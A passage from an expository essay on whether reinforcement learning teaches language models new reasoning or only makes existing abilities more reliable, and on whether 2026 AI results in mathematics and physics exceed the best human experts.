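and X is 73. After two failed starts the model found this equation, but it added the four totals to 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then added 437 and 468 to 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancelled, and it answered 73.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a pretrained Qwen model of 32 billion parameters with a version trained by reinforcement learning. When an attempt needed only a correct final answer to count as a success, the pretrained model caught up as the number of attempts grew. When the reasoning also had to be sound, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because the pretrained model predates those problems.

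Wen and colleagues also offer a reason why checking only answers can improve reasoning. Suppose that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, unsound reasoning does so 20% of the time, and 30% of attempts are sound. The average reward is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Sound attempts earn 0.49 more than this on average, and unsound ones 0.21 less, so GRPO makes sound reasoning more common even though only the answers are checked. This works only if sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, which they admit may not always be the case.

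There were so many solutions that the researchers used a model to judge them. It had only 8 billion parameters and might have rejected sound but untidy reasoning, although the researchers had it check each solution several times and read some of its verdicts themselves. Yue and colleagues had checked reasoning by hand, on a much smaller scale, and found at least one sound solution for most of the hardest problems that the pretrained model solved. On a set of physics-heavy problems, Wen and colleagues found no advantage for the trained model by either measure. Their objection about lucky guesses is also weak in programming, where a guess will almost never pass every test. The starting models overtook the trained ones there too.

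### Longer training

Another reply is that researchers stopped training too early. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued this in 2025 with ProRL, a much longer run of reinforcement learning on many kinds of problem. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) summarises their claim that prolonged training can enable a model to solve some problems that the starting model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

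*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four of ProRL's eight authors, tested the released ProRL models question by question. Each model got thousands of attempts at most questions, and a question counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The later ProRL model and its starting model both solved the same 2,388 of the 3,404 questions. ProRL also solved 48 that the starting model did not, but failed 175 that the starting model solved. If the two models were equally able, gains and losses would be similar in number, so chance is unlikely to explain more than three losses for every gain.

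The claim about ProRL is therefore right for some problems, but the losses were larger. ProRL mostly made the model more reliable. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first ProRL model succeeded 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, and both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. The starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so these figures do not show what the same training would do to a purely pretrained model.

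*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training first narrows what a model can solve and later widens it. Wu and colleagues saw something closer to the opposite when they followed a different model through 300 training steps. On two of the harder problem sets, coverage rose and then fell below its starting level. Three hundred steps may be too few to reach a widening phase, but they saw no sign of one.

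Both sides also struggle to define what it means for a solution to be "already there". Wu and colleagues note that a language model normally gives every possible text some probability above zero, so in a strict sense a pretrained model can write any solution. The important measure is the number of attempts it would need. Even 1,024 failures in a row show only, with 95% confidence, that the chance of success on each attempt is below about 0.3%.

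### Larger models and longer tasks

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence that training narrows a model. It compares 14 pretrained models with the finished versions that their developers released. The models are from the Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families and have between 3 and 35 billion parameters. The tasks required a series of actions, such as finding and buying a product on a simulated shopping site. Training might be expected to be indispensable for such tasks, because pretraining text contains few examples of them and a lucky guess at the end is not enough to succeed.

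The finished models were much more reliable, but the pretrained models often solved more tasks when they had up to 128 attempts and a simple harness that helped them use the tools. Later training raised the share of shopping tasks that the largest Gemma model always solved from zero to 26%, but it also raised the share that the model never solved from 12.4% to 44%. This left fewer tasks that the model solved only some of the time, much as in the invented pair of problems.

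The comparison covers everything the developers did after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning, so it can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Contest systems depend on extended reasoning, which the finished models can do before they act, but the researchers turned it off in the main tests.

### Building long solutions from short steps

Other studies find that a model can learn to combine familiar steps in ways it could not before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning does this by making each step more reliable. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the pretrained model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the solution about once in a million attempts, so even 256 attempts would almost certainly fail. If practice on easier problems raised the success rate of each step to 90%, the model would complete the solution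 in 12% of attempts, which puts a solution that was practically out of reach within its ability without teaching it any new steps.

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied models on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 64, for example, (3 + 5) × 8 works. After reinforcement learning, the models solved games with more numbers than they had practised on and used arrangements of operations that had not appeared in training. Some arrangements stayed difficult, especially those in which each operation depends on the result of another.

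*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to ordinary mathematics problems by joining them in pairs, so that the answer to one supplies a number needed in the other. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy after training on pairs, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on single problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%. These are average success rates, so they show that the models became more reliable on longer chains, but not whether they could already solve such chains occasionally.

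In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned individual mathematical skills well but usually failed on problems that required combining two of them. Their accuracy stayed near zero on problems that required a new kind of strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) likewise finds that reinforcement learning helps a model chain steps together, but mostly refines patterns from pretraining and produces no entirely new behaviour.

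The choice of training problems may explain much of the disagreement. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports experiments that controlled all of the models' training data. Reinforcement learning improved coverage at 128 attempts only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were hard for the model but within reach. This fits how GRPO works, since a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail has no effect on training.

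Cai and colleagues used that principle deliberately. They had five models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, attempt each problem 256 times to find the ones just within or just beyond reach. They then trained the models to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions to 20 of these problems, and followed this with reinforcement learning. They did this three times. On average, coverage at 256 attempts rose 9.8 points above the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. A small amount of imitation thus brought more problems within reach of reinforcement learning. The gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because some of the new ideas came from the stronger model.

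### From small models to contest winners

None of these studies tested a system that won a contest. The closest evidence is a preliminary experiment in Yue and colleagues' talk, which found the same pattern in Magistral-Medium as in the smaller models. Magistral-Medium, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, was near the leading models of mid-2025. Oh and colleagues found that the pretrained version overtakes the finished version in fewer attempts when the model is larger. On the shopping tasks, the largest pretrained Gemma model needed about three attempts to do so, while the smallest had not done so after 128. Within the range of sizes that researchers have tested, the narrowing does not lessen as models get larger.

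The amount of training is a bigger reason for caution. Yue and colleagues' own run lasted 450 steps, with fewer than half a million attempts at 2,000 problems in total. OpenAI and Google have not published these figures for their contest systems, but their training was probably far longer and more varied, and some of it used rewards that did more than check the answer. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods open-source developers use. Outsiders also can't repeat the test on the contest systems, because it requires thousands of attempts by the pretrained model, which companies seldom release for their leading systems.

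The two contest systems with published training records give mixed evidence. A short run of reinforcement learning added little to NVIDIA's smaller model, but reinforcement learning nearly doubled the number of very hard problems that GrandCode's solver could solve. Neither result includes a comparison with the pretrained model at large k, meaning with many attempts allowed per problem.

For a contest, greater reliability may be enough. A model that solved each of six olympiad problems 1% of the time would write a perfect paper about once in a trillion tries. It could do better by making hundreds of attempts at each problem, but it would then need a way to pick out the correct proofs, which no simple program can do. Claude Opus 5 wrote 24 accepted proofs in 24 tries without any selection. Even if its pretrained version could have written each of those proofs on rare occasions, the training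 raised it from a very low score to full marks.

### How imitation alone can beat its sources

Even without reinforcement learning, a model can outperform the people it learned from. The chess models of Zhang and colleagues did so by playing the move they rated most probable, which is in effect a majority vote among the players they learned from.

Suppose eleven judges answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least six of them are:

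Σ C(11, j) × 0.6^j × 0.4^(11−j), for j from 6 to 11, ≈ 0.75,

where C(11, j) is the number of ways to choose j judges out of 11. The group is right 75% of the time, although no member does better than 60%.

In the chess experiment, the benefit was concentrated in a few positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the model's chance of winning after each possible move. Choosing the most probable move raised that chance by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. The likely reason is that weak players often play sensibly until they blunder at a critical moment. Different players blunder in different ways, so the good move is still the most common choice.

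The vote fails when the judges tend to be wrong about the same questions. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time on half of the questions, which are easy, and only 30% of the time on the other half, which contain a trap. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall. The majority is almost always right on the easy questions but only 8% of the time on the traps, for an average of 54%, which is worse than a single judge.

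The square-root equation is a trap of this kind. Reinforcement learning works much better on it than voting does, because a model that answers correctly 30% of the time will be right at least once in nearly every group of 16 attempts.

### What each account predicts about the best author

A majority vote removes errors, but Zhang and colleagues say their results give no evidence of solutions beyond a human expert's ability. Abreu and colleagues extended the work, but their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills either. Voting can make a model better than the typical author, and better than every individual author if their mistakes differ. On a problem that only the best author can solve, voting does harm because the other solutions outvote the correct one.

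If reinforcement learning only concentrates what the pretrained model can already do, it can still make a rare solution common. A pretrained model that imitates the best author in its training data once in 100 attempts could learn to do so almost every time, provided a checker can detect the successes. The trained model might then match the best author in each of many fields, which no single person can do. Surpassing the best author on a given problem would be harder, because the pretrained model would occasionally have to write something better than any of its sources, perhaps by combining ideas from several of them. Progress should also slow as the trained model's pass@1 approaches the pretrained model's pass@k. In Yue and colleagues' tests on new problems, those figures were still about 40 points apart, which left plenty of room for improvement.

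If reinforcement learning can build long solutions from short steps, there is no obvious reason for progress to stop at the level of the best author. As the model becomes more reliable, it can solve problems that need longer solutions, and those become the next training problems. This is close to what Silver and Sutton expect of learning from experience. Progress would still depend on a reliable checker and a supply of problems at the right difficulty. *OMEGA*'s results suggest that it would be slowest on problems that need an idea unlike any the model has used before.

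A direct test would give the pretrained version of a reasoning model many thousands of attempts at problems that the reasoning model has solved and the best experts have not. Frequent success would suggest that training only concentrates existing ability, while complete failure would suggest that it adds new ability. No leading developer appears to have published such a test.

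## Whether beating contestants means exceeding the best authors

At the mathematical olympiads, the ICPC and the AtCoder algorithm finals, someone had solved each problem before the contest began, because setters need a solution to write a marking scheme or test programs. A system with a perfect score has therefore solved, faster than the contestants, problems that at least one person could already solve. Such a contest can show that a system falls short of the best author, but not that it exceeds them.

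### What the setters' solutions prove

This argument makes setters look stronger than they are. A problem gets onto the paper only if its setter can solve it, so the setters as a group always have full marks. Suppose ten experts write one problem each, and each could solve only 20% of the others' problems, even with weeks to spare. An expert would then solve their own problem and, on average, 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 of the others, for a total of 2.8 out of ten. A system that solves all ten matches each expert on that expert's own problem and does much better than any of them on the whole paper.

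Problem setters can also start from a solution and work backwards. Someone who notices that 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) can ask contestants to factor 8,051, and the contestants have to find the trick themselves. The setter might have missed the trick if someone else had posed the problem.

Sometimes one person knows how to solve every problem in a contest. maroonrk set all five problems in the 2026 AtCoder algorithm final, so OpenAI's system earned its perfect score there on problems that maroonrk already knew how to solve. This argument doesn't apply to heuristic contests, because nobody knows the best answer in advance, though Psyho guessed after the 2026 heuristic final that people might have matched OpenAI's system with some more days of work. Testing whether a system exceeds the best authors requires problems that experts have worked on for years without success.

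### A conjecture from 1946

OpenAI announced the first prominent result of this kind on 20 May 2026. One of its unreleased models had found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls it the first historically significant proof by an AI model.

The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, while the corners of two unit equilateral triangles that share a side give five. Erdős conjectured that for large n the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics to find arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows.

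The model went further than everyone who had written about the problem in 80 years, but human mathematicians built on its result and substantially improved it within weeks.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released more than 370 results. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) highlights a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, which had become a central question about the limits of computation.

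A unique game is a set of variables with rules that link them in pairs, so that in each rule the value of one variable fixes the value of the other. Suppose the values are 0, 1 and 2, and counting wraps round from 2 to 0. The rules y = x + 1, z = y + 1 and x = z + 1 can all hold, with x = 0, y = 1 and z = 2. If the last rule is x = z + 2 instead, following the rules from x back to x adds 4, which is the same as adding 1. Then x would have to equal x + 1, which is impossible, so at most two of the three rules can hold.

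When all the rules can hold at once, a program can easily find the values by trying each value for one variable and following the rules from there. This method fails if even a few rules must be broken. The conjecture is that, with enough possible values, it is NP-hard to tell games in which 99% of the rules can hold at once from games in which at most 1% can, and likewise for percentages even closer to 100 and 0. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

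The proof settles how well fast programs can approximate many other problems. One is Max Cut, the problem of dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A standard method always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the proof implies that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard.

Aaronson quotes messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. She read OpenAI's paper on the night of its release and called its main device a "completely new bizarre code". A code here is a redundant way to write down a value, so that a checker can catch a false one after reading only a few symbols. The familiar long code records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the value, which takes 2³ = 8 symbols if there are three possible values. Moshkovitz wrote that the new proof uses a strange recursive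 construction instead of the long code or its shorter relative. She still suspects that a more natural proof exists.

This was a first reading, and Aaronson wrote the next day that people had understood almost none of the released proofs. Her judgement that the construction is new depends on that reading, though the proof's correctness does not, because a program has checked a version of it in Lean. But a specialist can recognise an unfamiliar construction long before she has followed the whole argument.

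People seem to have guided the model very little. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports OpenAI's statement that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service at the time. Both statements describe the release as a whole, and a problem this hard may have taken more prompting or computation.

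The proof's debt to earlier human work is harder to measure. Khot posed the question, and specialists had written about it for more than two decades. Moshkovitz complained that the paper cites a lot of earlier work without explaining why it applies, and that many of the citations are irrelevant. Human experts were also still making progress, although the model reached the full proof first. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that rumours of OpenAI's proof reached Dor Minzer, a leading expert at MIT, on 11 September, and that three computer scientists then hurried to publish a milestone result of their own.

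### The Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) presents the easiest version of the statement, which is about counting primes. If each whole number x above 1 were prime by chance, with probability 1/ln(x), we would expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. The true number is 78,498, which is 129 fewer. Under the hypothesis, the difference up to n never grows much beyond √n, which is 1,000 when n is a million.

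AI systems had approached the proof in stages. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line, and mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them do. Claude raised this to 67.2%, drawing on decades of human research. By October, another AI proof had shown that none of the zeros is more than 3/8 away from the line, which limits the error in the prime count to roughly n^(7/8). For n = 10¹⁶, that is about 10¹⁴, compared with 10⁸ under the full hypothesis.

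*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's account, which describes joint work. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that appeared together in a simpler setting, and he found the right place to try them. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline starts with an OpenAI result of 6 October and ends on 16 November.

The proof is based on a human one. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers, and Sergei Stepanov later found a more elementary argument for it. His argument relies on repeated roots. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting each as often as it is repeated. If every solution of some equation is a root of that polynomial repeated at least five times, the equation has at most 100/5 = 20 solutions. Differentiation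 shows whether a root is repeated, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

Alpöge and Claude replaced the repetition with a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Claude's suggestion for the length of the chain impressed Alpöge most. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude proposed √X lifts, or about 100 for a count up to 10,000.

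No person had a finished proof. Mowshowitz mentions a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Maria Masullo that takes a different route, but Masullo himself says it has problems and is far from ready. Alpöge and Claude therefore went beyond every earlier author. But this compares a mathematician using a model with mathematicians working without one, and the only account of how the two divided the work is Alpöge's. The comparison doesn't show whether Claude would have found the proof without Alpöge's plan, or how far Alpöge would have got alone.

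The evidence that the proof is correct is much better. Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) that independent mathematicians ran the proof through several Lean checkers the day after the announcement. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it. Aaronson warns that Lean has had bugs that allowed proofs of 0 = 1, but adds that nobody has yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one have failed.

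### Errors in the experts' answers

Physics provides a different kind of evidence, from cases in which a human solution existed but was wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished research-level problems in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer and typically requiring about a day or less of a world expert's time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 correctly, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. The researchers first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions.

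An answer key with errors hides a solver's superiority over the experts who wrote it. If four of the 50 answers in a key were wrong, a solver who made no mistakes would score 46, and one who made the same four mistakes as the experts would score 50. Only someone who rechecks the disputed problems can tell that the first solver was better. Such errors may be common. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had experts re-grade models' answers to physics problems and concluded that existing evaluations were broken and that models were close to the maximum on leading benchmarks.

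The corrections show that the model was more accurate than the experts' first versions. They are weaker evidence that it exceeds the best authors, who can revise their work. An expert who can recognise an error after a model's answer points to it might also have caught it by rechecking the calculation.

The model may also have relied heavily on existing physics literature. Accuracy changed only slightly when the researchers removed web search and the relevant background papers, which they interpret as a sign that the models had memorised much of that literature. They also discuss why agents that calculate so well had not yet led any breakthrough in theoretical physics. The problems came with a clear question and a checkable answer, but physicists also have to find such questions.

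### One problem and a whole field

A system that finds a proof for an open problem exceeds every human author on that problem. To exceed them across a field, it would have to do better than the best expert on most of the field's problems, including those that people can already solve.

A list of the open problems a system has solved cannot establish that it exceeds the best authors. Nobody has solved an open problem, so a system can do no worse on it than the best author, whereas on a contest problem, which somebody has already solved, it can do no better. Suppose people have solved 900 of a field's 1,000 problems, and two systems each solve 40 of the remaining 100. The first system could also have solved all 900 without help, but the second could have solved only 600. Their lists of new results would be equally long, even though the second system cannot solve a third of the problems that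 human experts have solved.

Unpublished problems with known answers help to fill this gap, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 49 out of 50 suggests few weaknesses in calculation across theoretical physics. AI systems were less reliable at proofs a few months earlier. In June 2026 a group of mathematicians published the second round of First Proof, which Nature describes as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The Washington Post reports that seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one of four AI systems, while the other three received none. The systems behind the autumn's results are newer and evidently stronger.

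Those results come closer to supporting a claim about whole fields because they are numerous and span many areas. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* states that the company began training a new model on 28 August, and that by 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems across most areas of mathematics. No mathematician has solved major problems in so many areas. The model therefore exceeds any individual author in breadth, although the combined experts in each field are a more demanding comparison.

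Researchers had already worked seriously on these questions. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) writes that an earlier batch of results, which OpenAI announced in the summer, included a problem he had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student and that had led to some of the work he is proudest of.

Some of the October results also went against expert opinion. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could quickly carry out any operation on its memory if it had the right lookup table. Most researchers expected that it couldn't, but OpenAI's model proved that it can. A model that only repeated the majority view of its sources would have started from the wrong answer.

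More than one company's systems can do this. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of a conjecture by Leslie Valiant, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. The conjecture compares two ways to combine the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Short sequences of additions and multiplications can compute the determinant even for large grids. Valiant conjectured that no short sequence can compute the permanent of a large grid. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs show the number of operations must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size n. Anthropic's lower bound is exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) and OpenAI's is the slightly weaker exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))), where Ω means "at least some constant times".

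Even so, the best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ operations, far more than either bound requires, and neither people nor AI systems have closed the gap. Researchers long regarded Valiant's problem as a warm-up for whether P equals NP, which also remains open. OpenAI has published statistics on how many problems its model attempted, and failures matter as much as successes for a claim about a whole field. The results so far show that the leading systems exceed every human author on many problems in many fields, but not yet that they do at least as well as human experts on every problem.

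### Correct proofs that are hard to read

A good author also writes arguments that other people can follow. The olympiad results were already mixed on this measure. The IMO's president called most of Google DeepMind's 2025 proofs easy to follow, while OpenAI's read like rough notes. However, an olympiad proof is only a page or two long, and its graders know what to expect.

The research papers were much worse. Moshkovitz found the one on unique games so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. She had to ask OpenAI's own model what one component of the proof was supposed to achieve, and the model put the answer together from claims scattered through the paper. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* collected similar reactions to the release's 722 papers. Chaim Goodman-Strauss, an expert on tilings, found new ideas in a paper on a three-dimensional tile but called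 it "unnecessarily difficult to read" and guessed that it was typical.

Bad writing does not put a result in doubt when a program has checked a complete and accurate Lean version of it. The Riemann proof, an extreme case, came as 17.4 million lines of Lean with no ordinary paper. Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026) reports that Alpöge admitted the code is full of rubbish, though it passes the checker.

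OpenAI had Lean versions for only about 42% of its papers at first. For the others, a reader has to understand the argument to know whether it is a proof. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, found several papers in his area too vague to contain an identifiable error. OpenAI withdrew three other papers within days over a misplaced minus sign. Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, said some of the Lean versions seemed to prove weaker statements than the papers did, though he had not confirmed this.

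A month before the October release, 25 Fields Medallists argued that solving problems was the wrong goal. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that language models can solve major open problems in many fields. According to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), they regard solving a problem as a tool and a proxy for the real aim, conceptual understanding. A famous problem works as a landmark because solving it has usually required a new idea, which mathematicians then present in talks, simplify and eventually teach to students. The medallists warn that if companies treat the number of solved problems as a score, answers may arrive faster than anyone can learn from them, and solving problems will stop being a good proxy for understanding.

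More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, but others dissented, including the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, who advises OpenAI on how to release its results. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. Nguyen agrees that understanding is what matters but argues that mathematicians have repeatedly changed what they count as understanding, or even as a proof. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, took decades and fills thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians may have to work out together what an AI proof means, as they already do for some human proofs.

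Nguyen's example shows that a human proof can also be too long for any one reader, so length alone does not put the AI proofs below the work of the best authors. But human mathematicians can usually explain the main ideas of their proofs and answer questions about them, and other experts can build on what they say. Alpöge expects the Riemann proof to become much simpler, perhaps very soon. Aaronson thinks mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct its ideas for themselves.
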